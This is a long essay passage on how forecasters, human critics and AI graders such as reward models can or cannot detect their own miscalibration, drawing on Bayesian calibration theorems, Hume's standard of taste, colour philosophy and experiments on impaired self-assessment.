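| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

This judge would do much better to report 0.6 than 0.8, but it calculates expected loss from its own beliefs, so 0.8 will have the lowest expected loss however wrong those beliefs are. Asking it to choose the report with the lowest expected loss therefore doesn't test whether its beliefs are accurate.

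The result depends on how one measures accuracy. If the penalty were the plain distance from the outcome, a judge that assigned the outcome a probability of 0.8 would have an expected penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and only 0.20 for reporting 1, so it would expect to score better by exaggerating. Statisticians call the Brier score proper because it gives no such incentive. Immodesty also doesn't prevent learning, because a judge that expects its current probabilities to score best can still revise them when new labels arrive.

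### Dawid's theorem

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves a related result about a series of forecasts. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability and he updates them by conditioning on what he learns. Each day he states a probability of rain for the next day, knowing whether it rained on all previous days. A critic then selects a test set of days, using any rule that relies only on information available before each outcome. The set might contain every day, every day with a forecast near 0.3, or every day that follows a wet one.

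The theorem shows that a coherent forecaster is certain he will turn out to be calibrated on every such test. He assigns probability one to the claim that, as the test set grows without limit, the difference between the share of rainy days in it and his average forecast for all the days in it will shrink to zero.

The proof uses the fact that each forecast is the forecaster's own expectation of the outcome, so given everything he knows, he expects each day's outcome minus its forecast to be zero. Under his own probabilities, the running total of these differences behaves like a gambler's winnings from fair bets. Such a total typically grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bets, so the average per bet shrinks to zero. The critic can't change this by choosing which days to count, because he has to choose each day before seeing its outcome.

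Dawid concludes that a forecaster who adjusts his chosen probabilities to fit his track record is being incoherent, a consequence he finds disturbing. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that he thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. By his own probabilities, these events are independent tosses of a fair coin. Even if the maximum exceeds his number on 80% of days for years, he must still give the next day a probability of 0.5, because he already used whatever he was prepared to learn from the record when he chose the number.

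Coherent forecasters need not be accurate. In a published comment on the paper, Joseph Kadane pointed out that a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day is coherent. By the theorem, this person would also be certain of being calibrated.

Dawid responded by doubting that coherence is always required. He thought a forecaster should treat his own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program, and change them if they matched the record badly, even though this is incoherent. He left open whether any coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can. Any forecaster fails if it rains whenever the forecast probability of rain is below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise, because every forecast is then off by at least 0.5.

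### What changes without feedback

The theorem requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, but many graders never learn whether their verdicts were right. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found that without such feedback, a coherent assessor expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if it regards them as independent.

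Suppose a coherent grader assigns equal probability to 50% and 90% of long answers being good. Its probability that any one long answer is good is then 0.7. If it grades a million long answers without feedback, it will give each one 0.7, although its own probabilities imply that the actual share of good answers will be close to 0.5 or 0.9. It can therefore predict that it will be miscalibrated by about 0.2, but not in which direction. With feedback, ten labelled answers of which five were good would make the 50% figure about 165 times as probable as the 90% figure, and the grader's next forecast would be about 0.50.

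So a rational grader can detect that it is systematically miscalibrated, and by how much, and still have no reason to change any verdict unless it also learns the direction of the error.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

In *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, Belot (2013) argues that a forecaster's certainty of success is even less reasonable than Dawid thought. He imagines two players who build an infinite weather record by taking turns adding finite stretches of days. The first player wants the forecaster to be calibrated, and the second wants him to fail. On each turn, the second player makes it snow whenever the forecast chance of snow is below 0.5 and keeps it dry otherwise, until the average error on either the low-forecast or the high-forecast days reaches about a quarter. The first player cannot stop this from happening repeatedly, so the forecaster's record never settles.

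Topologists treat a set of sequences as negligible if, when two players take turns extending a sequence, the second can always keep it out of the set. Every forecaster is miscalibrated on all but a negligible set of sequences, yet every coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) extends this complaint to learning in general. He argues that Bayesian theory requires a kind of arrogance, because agents must be certain they will succeed even at tasks designed so that they typically fail.

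Sequences that are typical in this sense can still be improbable. If a fair coin decides the weather, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated with probability one, even though the sequences on which he succeeds are topologically negligible. The objection is most worrying if something chooses outcomes in response to the forecasts, as the second player does. Weather doesn't do this, but a model trained to raise a grader's score comes closer.

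*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues) argues that Belot's topological conditions are self-defeating because they would require extreme prior opinions about, for example, how observed frequencies behave in the long run. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2019) replies that these conditions are stronger than any Belot endorses, and that there is a more compelling version of his argument.

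In his reply to Belot, Adam Elga rejects countable additivity, a premise of the convergence theorems. This rule says that the probability that at least one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Bayesians who don't accept it as a requirement of rationality can be less than certain that their opinions will converge to the truth. Elga concludes that Bayesian theory permits humility after all.

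Dropping countable additivity gives a grader only limited room for self-doubt. Dawid had already suggested that it would not change his general conclusion, and a finite calculation supports him. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the daily errors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of 10,000 of them has a variance of at most 1/40,000. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean, he must assign a probability of at most 0.01 to his average error exceeding 0.05 in either direction. Because this calculation involves no infinite sums, a coherent forecaster with feedback can doubt his calibration in the infinite limit and still be almost certain of being calibrated over the next 10,000 forecasts.

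### Believing that one's own beliefs are wrong

Evidence of bias can still come from outside the faculty. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005), Andy Egan and Adam Elga ask whether a rational agent could accept such evidence and keep its beliefs. They define an anti-expert on a subject as someone whose confident opinions about it tend to be false. They argue that a coherent agent who knows what it believes can't consider itself an anti-expert.

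An agent that knows it gives a claim a probability of 0.9 must give a probability of 0.1 to being confidently wrong about it, since it is wrong only if the claim is false. Across several claims, the number it expects to get wrong is the sum of the probabilities it gives to their being false. A judge that gives each of a hundred answers a 0.8 probability of being good therefore expects 20 of them to be bad. To expect 40 bad ones, it would have to lower its average probability to 0.6, and it would then no longer hold the beliefs it had found to be wrong.

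The same argument applies to a judge that gives long answers a 0.7 probability of being good and then sees labels that mark only half of them as good. It can accept the labels and move to 0.5, which removes the bias, or reject them and stay at 0.7. If it is coherent, it can't accept that half are good and stay at 0.7, so it can't believe that its present probabilities for long answers are 0.2 too high.

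A coherent judge can still respond to evidence of its errors, and it corrects an error as it detects it. It can also believe that its verdicts last week were too generous, or that its first impressions of long answers run 0.2 too high, and subtract 0.2 before reporting. The argument rules out only that it continues to believe its present, considered opinions contain a known error. People sometimes seem to have such beliefs, as when they call themselves hopeless optimists about deadlines and then name another optimistic date. This can happen because they are not fully coherent, or because they don't know exactly what they believe.

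### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Lewis's and Dawid's arguments make self-trust look almost compulsory, but a case that philosophers often discuss suggests the opposite. A pilot calculates from her fuel, speed and distance that she can reach a more distant airport, and her calculation is correct. She then learns that her altitude makes hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, likely. Suppose pilots with hypoxia get such calculations right only 60% of the time and feel perfectly clear-headed. She rechecks her calculation and it still looks right, but it would also look right if she were impaired.

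Her new information is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the reliability of her own judgment, not about how much fuel is in the tank. Most people think it should make her much less confident, even though her original reasoning was sound.

Calibrationism turns this reaction into the rule that a thinker's confidence in a conclusion should equal the reliability she could expect of her reasoning before she considered the details. For the pilot, the rule gives a confidence of 0.6. Roger White stated a version of it in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), though he had doubts about it.

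One difficulty is that this rule gives a pilot who botched the sum the same 0.6 confidence in her wrong answer. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz, in *Respecting All the Evidence* (2015), instead apply the 0.6 to the answer that the evidence supports, so a pilot who wrongly concludes that she has enough fuel should give that conclusion only 0.4. But to follow this rule, she has to know which answer the evidence supports, which hypoxia makes hard to tell. Miriam Schoenfield objects to both versions in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (2015). If the rule applies to whatever the thinker concludes, then in many cases it leaves good reasoning with no role in rational belief. If it applies to what the evidence supports, it fails to deliver the verdicts that made calibrationism attractive.

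Schoenfield later offered a defence that also explains why the Brier score seemed to favour self-trust. It rests on the difference between how accurate a thinker would be if she carried out a policy perfectly and how accurate she would be if she only planned to carry it out. For example, if the answer the evidence supports is right 99% of the time, the policy "give 0.99 to the answer the evidence supports" has an expected Brier loss of about 0.01 when carried out perfectly. If a pilot adopts this policy but picks the right answer only 60% of the time, her expected loss is 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.99², or about 0.39. The policy "give 0.6 to whatever answer I reach" would reduce her expected loss to 0.24, although it is far worse than the first policy for a perfect reasoner.

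Maria Lasonen-Aarnio raises a more basic objection in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014). A thinker might misapply any rule for responding to higher-order evidence, and she could receive evidence that she has done so. A further rule for that situation could be misapplied too. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when the believer has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't.

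The practical form of this worry matters most for graders. The pilot has to judge how likely hypoxia is at her altitude and how much it affects arithmetic, using a brain that may be short of oxygen. If she decides that she is 95% reliable, calibrationism implies that she should be 95% confident. Higher-order evidence therefore comes with no guarantee, but it can still be useful because the tasks differ in difficulty. Comparing an altimeter with a number on a card is easier than a fuel calculation, and she can write the card before takeoff, while her judgment is sound. How often hypoxic people notice that anything is wrong is an empirical question.

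The pilot's evidence gives one overall figure for her reliability. Such a figure would not help the earlier grader, which gives 0.7 to both long and short answers. Its overall record is exactly 70%, so a calibrationist who knew only that figure would advise no change. Higher-order evidence could correct this grader only if it came separately for long and short answers.

### Which premises fail for a reward model

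Lewis, Dawid, and Egan and Elga all reason about an agent that has beliefs about its own accuracy and revises its beliefs when it learns something. A reward model in use does neither. Its parameters are fixed, it receives no outcomes, and it outputs only a score for the answer it is given. It assigns no probability to the claim that it overrates long answers, so it can be neither modest nor immodest about its accuracy. Dawid remarked that his dilemma would be "harmless" for a constructed statistical system, because its users apply it tentatively and modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with reality.

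The anti-expert argument fails in a more troubling way. In a coherent agent, accepting evidence of a bias removes the bias, but a fixed reward model can keep overrating long answers indefinitely, even when labels stored on the same computer prove that it does. An engineer, however, can coherently believe that the model's present scores are systematically wrong, and can subtract the error. She can apply the calibrationist's rule from outside, using the model's measured reliability on each kind of answer, without the model's impairment affecting her calculations.

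Coherence gives little protection against systematic miscalibration. A Bradley-Terry reward model that gives A a probability of 0.8 of beating B automatically gives B a probability of 0.2 of beating A, however biased its scores are. A judge that gives each answer a probability of 0.6 of being better when it comes first is incoherent, because the two probabilities should sum to 1. Replacing both with 0.5 lowers its total Brier loss from 0.52 to 0.50, whichever answer is better. A reward model that scores each answer separately never produces this inconsistency, so checking for it cannot reveal the model's bias.

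Titelbaum's point about no-lose investigations still applies, because it concerns the test and assumes nothing about what is being tested. Developers can run a no-lose investigation without noticing when they check a reward model for length bias against new labels from the people who labelled its training data, because the new labels share any bias the model learned from those people.

A language-model judge falls between the pilot and the reward model. Its parameters are usually fixed, like the reward model's, but it can give a different verdict after reading a warning about its length bias or a table of its past errors. It has to interpret the warning with the same parameters that produced the bias, which is a practical case of Lasonen-Aarnio's worry. But subtracting 0.2 from the score of every answer over 500 words takes much less judgment than deciding how good those answers are.

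## Correct taste and correct colour vision in philosophy

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that an answer has a true quality, whatever any judge thinks of it. This is less certain for taste and colour, where being right seems to depend on how people respond to things. If a poem is beautiful because people respond to it in a certain way, a critic who responds differently might be mistaken or just different. Much of what learned graders score raises the same doubt, because no test can settle whether a letter is graceful in the way that a test can settle whether code runs.

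### Hume's feverish man

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argues that taste can be wrong even though beauty depends on feeling. He is answering the argument that a thousand different feelings about one poem are all right, because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. On that argument, opinions differ from feelings because they refer to something outside the mind, so only one of a thousand different opinions about a subject can be true. Hume thinks ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, level with Milton is as absurd as thinking a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

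Hume's solution is that the organs of taste can work well or badly. A man with a fever would not claim to judge flavours, nor would a man with jaundice claim to judge colours. Every creature has "a sound and a defective state", and only the sound state can supply a standard. Hume says that an object's true colour is how it appears in daylight to a healthy eye, even if colour is "merely a phantasm of the senses". So correctness can depend on people's responses without every response being correct.

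Hume doesn't say how the feverish man knows that he has a fever, but obviously he can tell from being hot, shivering and weak, none of which he senses through his palate. If a bitter taste were his only symptom, he would probably think the soup was bitter. Knowing that he has a fever, he can infer that his palate is unreliable, but he learns very little about the soup. To find out how his palate errs, he would have to taste something whose flavour he already knew, such as honey.

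### Which defects a critic could notice

Hume says a true judge has five qualities: good sense, delicacy of taste, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges. He also describes how a critic goes wrong without each quality, and some of these failings would be much easier for the critic to notice in himself than others. An unpractised critic is confused and hesitant, which he can feel. Hume remarks that everyone claims to have delicacy, but a critic without it responds only to a work's more obvious qualities and has no sense of missing anything.

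Hume says that a first reading is hurried, and that a florid and superficial style pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. A critic misled by ornament may therefore discover the mistake by rereading, because the hurry and novelty have gone. A language-model judge that reads the same text twice under the same instructions does not get this benefit.

### The key and the leather thong

To explain delicacy, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

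The key in the cask is an outside anchor, because even a person with no palate could see it. A vote would have gone against the kinsmen, since all the other drinkers shared the same insensitivity. The kinsmen also disagreed with each other, and each had missed something the other tasted. Hume insists that their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, but harder to prove.

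The key proves only that the wine contained iron and leather. It doesn't show that they made the wine worse. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, points out that the story lacks anything to connect detecting an ingredient with judging quality. Hume makes the connection through rules of art, which are generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. He thinks these rules can convince a bad critic of his own defect in three steps:

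1. Someone shows the critic an accepted principle.
2. The critic sees examples of it and agrees, from his own taste, that they have the effect the principle describes.
3. Someone proves that the same principle applies to the present work, where he felt nothing.

The critic "must conclude" that the fault lies in himself. The same procedure might be applied to a language-model judge. The judge gives a two-sentence answer a low score because the second sentence repeats the first, and it classifies repetition in general as a fault. An engineer then shows it a two-page answer that it scored highly and underlines six sentences that repeat earlier ones. The judge's low score for the short answer is now evidence against its high score for the long one.

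This lets an impaired faculty help expose its own impairment, using the cases it gets right. It works for a critic whose taste is dull, because he still responds to strong examples, but a critic who enjoys repetition everywhere will reject the principle at the second step. Windsor also thinks that "must" is too strong, because a rule gives only a defeasible reason. For example, unnatural proportions may be a blemish in an Italian baroque painting but not in a Cubist one.

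MacLachlan (1986), in *Hume and the Standard of Taste*, notices that Hume changed Cervantes's story. In the original, one kinsman only touches the wine with the tip of his tongue, the other only sniffs it, and nobody ridicules them. Hume added the conflict with other people. MacLachlan then finds that the story doesn't match its application, because the key vindicates two people against a majority, whereas the rules of art show a critic that he is wrong because he departs from the general judgment.

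This weakens the rules as an anchor. They summarise the tastes of many people, so they would include any distortion that all of those people shared, whereas the key doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Hume writes that if the supposed faults of a work turn out to please people, "they cannot be faults", so he would deny that a distortion shared by every sound judge in every age was an error.

### The circularity objection

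If good art is what true judges approve, and true judges are the people who approve good art, the definition doesn't help anyone identify either. Peter Kivy described this circularity in a 1967 article, which Windsor quotes, and tried to avoid it. He argued that only two of the five marks of a true judge, practice and comparison, depend on knowing which works are good. People can recognise good sense and freedom from prejudice in other areas of life. He thought they could recognise delicacy too, through a person's general emotional sensitivity.

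Windsor accepts this for good sense and freedom from prejudice but not for delicacy. Hume recommended cultivating delicate taste to compensate for the sorrows of emotional sensitivity, which suggests that people can be sensitive without having delicate taste. Kivy himself saw another problem. Calling someone's sense "good" is already a value judgment, so the question of who is right only moves back a step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* reports that recent commentators have tended to follow Kivy in seeing a regress where earlier ones saw a circle.

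Jeffrey Wieand replied that the circle affects only how people identify true judges, who might exist and set the standard even if nobody could tell who they were. Windsor answers that this would leave no reason to believe in a standard. Even if the standard existed, people who couldn't identify the judges couldn't use it to find out whether their own taste is defective.

Windsor's own solution starts with works that have pleased people for centuries. Homer's reputation doesn't depend on first identifying the true judges, so critics can derive rules from his work, use them to test judges for delicacy, and then trust the delicate judges on new works. Jerrold Levinson also relies on lasting masterpieces. He describes true judges as people who can appreciate these works fully, and argues that the rest of us have reason to listen to them because they can lead us to more rewarding experiences.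 Windsor adds that almost everyone praises masterpieces, so praise is weak evidence of good judgment. A better test is whether the judge can pick out details that others miss, such as the oversized hand in Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*.

Developers do something similar when they check a judge on answers of known quality and then use it on new ones. This avoids the circularity, but it depends on the quality of the starting set. Windsor acknowledges that Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. A critic in 1800 who tested his taste against lasting reputations would have got the wrong answer about Caravaggio. Even a sound starting set may not contain the features that cause errors in judging new works.

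### Differences that nobody should correct

Hume doesn't expect sound judges to agree about everything. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. One person's ear is "entirely turned towards conciseness and energy", while another person delights in a copious style, and Hume says no standard can decide between these preferences. But he thinks a critic is wrong to approve of only one kind of writing and condemn the rest.

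A preference for longer answers could therefore be blameless. It is an error when the judge credits a padded answer with accuracy or thoroughness that it lacks, but it is harder to call it an error when two answers are equally accurate and the judge prefers the fuller one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Hume's search for a standard of taste leads to the problem of deciding which disagreements are blameless and which come from prejudice. A judge cannot tell a blameless preference from a prejudiced one by the preference alone, because in both cases it prefers one answer to the other.

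### Kant's young poet

In section 32 of his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant describes a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful. Neither the public nor his friends can persuade him otherwise. He may change the poem to win applause, but he still thinks they are wrong. He gives up his earlier verdict of his own accord only later, when practice has sharpened his judgment.

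Kant's reason is that a judgment of beauty has to rest on the judging person's own pleasure. Someone who calls a poem beautiful because other people do is reporting their pleasure as if it were his own. In section 33 Kant allows that a hundred dissenting voices may lead someone to doubt whether he has trained his taste on enough examples. Other people's disagreement can therefore make the poet suspect that something is wrong, but it can't correct his verdict.

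Hume's bad critic differs because an argument can oblige him to admit a defect he still can't feel. Kant denies that any proof could force a verdict of taste on someone. Kant's restriction matters less for a learned grader, which is meant to predict which answers are good. An engineer can replace its score with one based on better information, whether or not the grader can now detect the difference.

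The poet later judges that his taste has improved, but he uses his new taste to make that judgment. If years of bad company had coarsened his taste instead, he might be just as confident that his earlier verdicts were wrong.

### Response-dependent colour

Philosophers have developed Hume's remark about daylight and the healthy eye into fuller accounts of colour. On a response-dependent account, a surface is green if and only if it would look green to normal observers in standard conditions. A lone judge can be wrong because her eyes may be abnormal or the light may be unusual. Looking harder won't tell her which, so she needs information about the light, her eyes, or what other people see.

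The circularity objection returns if "normal observers" means people who see colours correctly. One way to avoid this is to choose them by how well they can tell shades apart. Some tests of colour vision hide a number in a pattern of coloured dots, and a person who can't find it fails, whatever names he gives the colours. Like the key in the cask, the hidden number is independent evidence of who can detect the difference.

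Quality could be defined in a similar way, so that an answer is good if labellers would prefer it. By this definition, a reward model that has learned its labellers' preference for long answers makes no mistake. To call that preference an error, one has to specify better conditions for judging, such as giving labellers an hour to check every claim. Hasty labellers are then like the feverish man, and an engineer can estimate the size of the error by giving some of them that hour.

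### Normal observers who disagree

Response-dependent accounts face a problem when people with healthy eyes disagree in good light. Colour scientists use the term "unique green" for a green with no trace of blue or yellow. C. L. Hardin's *Color for Philosophers* (1988) made philosophers aware that normal observers place unique green at wavelengths anywhere from about 490 to 520 nanometres, a range that covers roughly a tenth of the visible spectrum. Each observer's answers vary much less from trial to trial than answers vary between observers, so the spread isn't just noise.

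Suppose Ann sees pure green at 495 nanometres and Ben sees it at 515. A 505-nanometre light looks slightly yellowish to Ann and slightly bluish to Ben. Both pass every standard test of colour vision, so Hume's remedy of ignoring the defective organ does not apply.

A defender of response-dependence could define pure green by the average setting, say 505 nanometres. Ann would then be wrong by 10 nanometres and could find this out from a survey. But almost everyone else would be slightly wrong too, and the right answer would change with the population unless the definition fixed the group. Alternatively, the defender could say that a light of 505 nanometres is green but that there is no fact about whether it is purely green. This keeps only the broad verdicts, on which normal observers agree. Hume similarly held that Milton is better than Ogilby but that nothing settles whether a concise style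 is better than a copious one.

Realists hold that colours belong to objects independently of anyone's responses. Alex Byrne and David Hilbert identify a surface's colour with a type of reflectance, the share of light it reflects at each wavelength. On this view, if Ann and Ben disagree about a surface's colour, at least one of them misperceives it. Byrne and Hilbert accept that there may be no way to find out which. Michael Tye, in *The Puzzle of True Blue* (2006), explains this by arguing that human vision evolved to track broad colours reliably and had no need to get the finest shades right.

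Realism about colour allows for the most error by a lone judge and provides the least help in detecting it. An instrument can measure a surface's reflectance exactly, but it can't determine which reflectance counts as pure green, because people learned to apply that term by looking. Jonathan Cohen, Hardin and Brian McLaughlin objected to Tye that nothing seems to make one normal observer right and another wrong. Realists can coherently reply that a fact may exist without being discoverable. But accepting that reply means believing in an error that no test could reveal, and there seems to be little reason to do so for fine shades.

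According to relationalism, which Jonathan Cohen defends in *The Red and the Real* (2009), colours are relations between objects, observers and viewing conditions. So the light is yellowish green for Ann and bluish green for Ben, and both see it correctly. Ann can hardly be wrong about the light's colour for her, here and now, but she can be wrong about its colour for Ben, or for herself under a different lamp. She can discover such errors by asking Ben or changing the lamp.

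If quality worked this way, a judge's score would be correct as a report of what is good for that judge. But developers almost always want to know what is good for users, and a judge can be wrong about that even when its score accurately reflects its own preference. So even if relationalism is true, judges can still make the errors that matter in practice, though the evidence for those errors lies outside the judge.

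### The inverted spectrum

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the experience that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would use the same colour words and sort flowers the same way, so Locke thought neither could ever discover the difference.

The example can be made precise. Treat colour experiences as points in a space where the distance d between two points measures how different they look. An inversion f replaces each experience with another, and it preserves similarity if

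d(f(a), f(b)) = d(a, b)

for every pair of experiences a and b. Everything a person says about which shades match, or which of two shades is closer to a third, depends only on these distances. A person born with such an inversion would therefore make all the same comparisons as everyone else. This has the same structure as the identification limit, since two different arrangements lead to the same judgments.

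Real colour space is less symmetrical than a circle, so some inversions are detectable in principle. Hardin argued that people can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow. Suppose, with invented figures, that people can distinguish 20 shades in the first range and 12 in the second. Someone with an inversion that swapped red with green and blue with yellow would have only 12 experiences for the 20 purples, so he would confuse purples that other people can tell apart. Yellow also turns brown or olive when darkened, while blue still looks blue.

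These asymmetries would help a scientist more than the person who has the inversion. Someone with an inversion from birth would see 12 shades of purple and have no reason to expect 20. He would need outside information about how many shades other people distinguish, although a count is easier to trust than a judgement about how purple looks.

Memory can also reveal an inversion. If a man's colours switched overnight, he would wake to a yellow sky and know at once that something had happened. But Daniel Dennett pointed out in *Quining Qualia* (1988) that the man couldn't tell whether a surgeon had crossed the pathways from his eyes or had left his vision alone and altered his memories of how things used to look, because the sky would surprise him equally in either case.

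Dennett makes the same point about two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who have both stopped enjoying the coffee they once loved. Chase thinks the coffee tastes the same to him but his standards have risen. Sanborn thinks his standards are the same but the coffee now tastes different to him. Dennett argues that neither can establish by introspection that his explanation is right, though blind tastings might give some evidence. Both at least remember liking the coffee, whereas a change as slow as the yellowing of the eye's lens may never produce a noticeable contrast.

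An engineer can store a grader's old verdicts and have later versions score the same answers, which is more dependable than relying on memory as the coffee tasters do. A difference shows that something changed between versions, but, as with the tasters, it doesn't show which version was right. A bias that stayed the same from the first version onward would produce no difference.

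## Experiments on people who judge while impaired

Dennett's coffee tasters had no way to tell whether their palates or their standards had changed. Psychologists who study impairment can measure how well people perform and separately ask them how well they think they performed. They have done this with volunteers who were sleep-deprived, drunk or short of oxygen, and with people who were bad at a task. Many of these people notice that something is wrong, but few can accurately judge how badly they are performing.

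### Two weeks of short nights

In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) kept 48 healthy adults in a laboratory. Some spent 8, 6 or 4 hours in bed each night for two weeks, and others went without sleep for three nights. The volunteers repeatedly took an attention test that required a quick response to a signal, and responses slower than half a second counted as lapses.

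In the 6-hour and 4-hour groups, performance worsened over the 14 days until the deficits matched those of people who had missed up to two whole nights of sleep. Sleepiness ratings rose at first and then changed little. They also did not distinguish the two groups, although the 4-hour group performed worse. According to Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a company's summary of the paper, three sleepless days raised one of the ratings by more than 2 points, while two weeks of short nights raised it by about 1.

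The paper concludes that the volunteers were largely unaware of their growing deficits. This is a reasonable inference, but sleepiness ratings measure awareness of error only indirectly. A person can report accurately that she feels no sleepier than last week while missing twice as many signals. The volunteers' ratings may have been right. *Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) describes brain recordings from 18 people on the same schedules. Lapses accumulated faster the less people slept, but an electrical marker of sleepiness did not follow that pattern. If sleepiness did level off, the volunteers' mistake was to judge their performance by it.

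Other laboratories have mostly found the same early rise in sleepiness. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, young men's average sleepiness rating on a nine-point scale was 3.2 before a week of short nights, 4.7 after four nights and 4.7 after seven. But *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* lists several experiments with a modest later rise and one in which sleepiness built up strongly from the second night.

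### One sleepless night

In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 182 people to a normal night's sleep or a night without sleep. The next day, everyone took a set of five short tests on a phone three times. The tests covered attention, arithmetic, two kinds of memory and the ability to ignore a misleading word. After each test, participants rated their own performance from 1 to 9.

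A rating of 7 has no exact meaning, so the researchers used a coarse measure of accuracy. They counted a rating as correct if the person's rating and score were both above their respective medians or both below them. Sleep-deprived people were correct 55% of the time and rested people 59%. The estimated probability that the true gap exceeds 10 percentage points was under 1%, although the probability that it exceeds 1 point was 89%.

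These results are weak evidence that a sleepless night leaves self-knowledge almost intact. Guessing would have been correct about half the time, so the rested group had little self-knowledge to lose. Sundelin and colleagues acknowledge that this could have hidden a real effect. The measure was also demanding, because placing oneself above or below the median requires some idea of how other people did. A tired person could know that she was slower than usual and still not know how she ranked.

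As a group, the sleep-deprived volunteers noticed that they had done worse. Only 51% of their ratings were at or above the overall median, compared with 68% in the rested group, and their scores were generally lower too. But they could hardly tell which of them had done badly.

### Why the findings on sleep conflict

Sundelin and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that sleep loss made people overconfident in some, underconfident in others, and had no effect in the rest. Small samples and different measures probably explain part of this variation. Another part may depend on whether people lost a whole night's sleep or a few hours on several nights in a row. The review cites one experiment that tested both kinds of sleep loss with the same task. People were less aware of their errors after three short nights, but one night without sleep made no difference compared with a full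 night's sleep.

Yet people do notice some effects of short nights. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity* (Saksvik-Lehouillier, Saksvik and colleagues, 2020), 52 young adults slept about two hours less than usual for three nights at home. In a test that required pressing a button for every letter except X, they pressed it for X more often. They also rated their own performance lower, at 4.1 out of 10 after the first short night and 4.0 after the third, compared with 5.0 before the short nights.

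The two results are compatible because a person can sense that a test went badly without having noticed the particular mistakes. Brain recordings give some evidence that sleep loss weakens the ability to notice particular mistakes. Shortly after a mistake, the brain normally produces an electrical signal associated with detecting errors. The review *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1* reports that this signal is often smaller in people who have lost sleep.

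Leproult (2003), in *Individual differences in subjective and objective alertness in sleep deprivation*, found that people differ consistently in how alert they feel after losing sleep and in how alert they actually are, but that the two differences are unrelated. A supervisor therefore can't decide whom to send home just by asking a team who is most tired.

### Alcohol

Alcohol is useful to study because a breath test gives an exact figure to compare with the drinker's own estimate. *The hazardous (mis)perception of Self-estimated Alcohol intoxication and Fitness to drivE* (Köchling, Geis and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 90 German social drinkers were given beer or wine on two days at least a week apart. They were asked to come forward when they thought they had just reached the legal driving limit of 0.05%. Of those who said they had reached it, 39% were already over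 it on the first day and 53% on the second.

On the first day, however, the drinkers overestimated their alcohol level by an average of 0.005 points. On the second day their average error was zero, which the paper reports as an improvement in accuracy. But more of them were over the limit that day because they no longer had that margin of safety, and an unbiased guess is too low about half the time.

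The paper also suggests that awareness can improve such estimates, but its evidence for this is weak. Only one of the two groups found out when it had reached the limit, and neither group on its own showed a clear change between the two days.

People underestimate their blood alcohol more at higher levels. *Machine learning prediction of blood alcohol concentration* analysed 443,262 readings from 26,646 owners of a breathalyser linked to a phone app, which invited them to guess their level before each test. The median guess was 0.031 points too low. The reported slope implies that a user whose average reading was 0.010 higher than another's guessed only about 0.002 higher. These drinkers could tell that they had been drinking, but their guesses barely rose with the amount.

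Two driving experiments had different results on whether people know alcohol has impaired them. In *Effects of alcohol intoxication on driving performance*, Garrisson, Scholey and colleagues (2022) tested 17 people in a simulator after a placebo and after two doses of vodka, without telling them which drink they had. At an average alcohol level of 0.07%, the usual measure of weaving rose from 21.1 to 25.2 centimetres. Participants' confidence in their driving was 57.9 out of 100 after the placebo and 54.6 after the larger dose, a difference that chance could easily explain. With so few people and such varied ratings, the experiment could have missed a moderate fall in confidence.

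The 30 young drivers tested by Lowrie and Brownlow (2020), in *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, lowered their ratings sharply. They drove a simulator when rested, after 24 hours awake, and with slightly more alcohol in their breath than the Scottish limit allows:

| Condition | Deviation from the correct path | Self-rated ability to drive (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.33 | 4.7 |
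| After alcohol | 0.54 | 2.8 |
| After 24 hours awake | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| After 24 hours awake, then coffee | 0.71 | 3.4 |

These drivers knew they were impaired but were poor at judging how much. They reported feeling about equally impaired by alcohol and by sleep loss, although sleep loss slowed their reactions by 0.63 seconds and alcohol by only 0.12. Coffee made them feel better, but their steering got worse.

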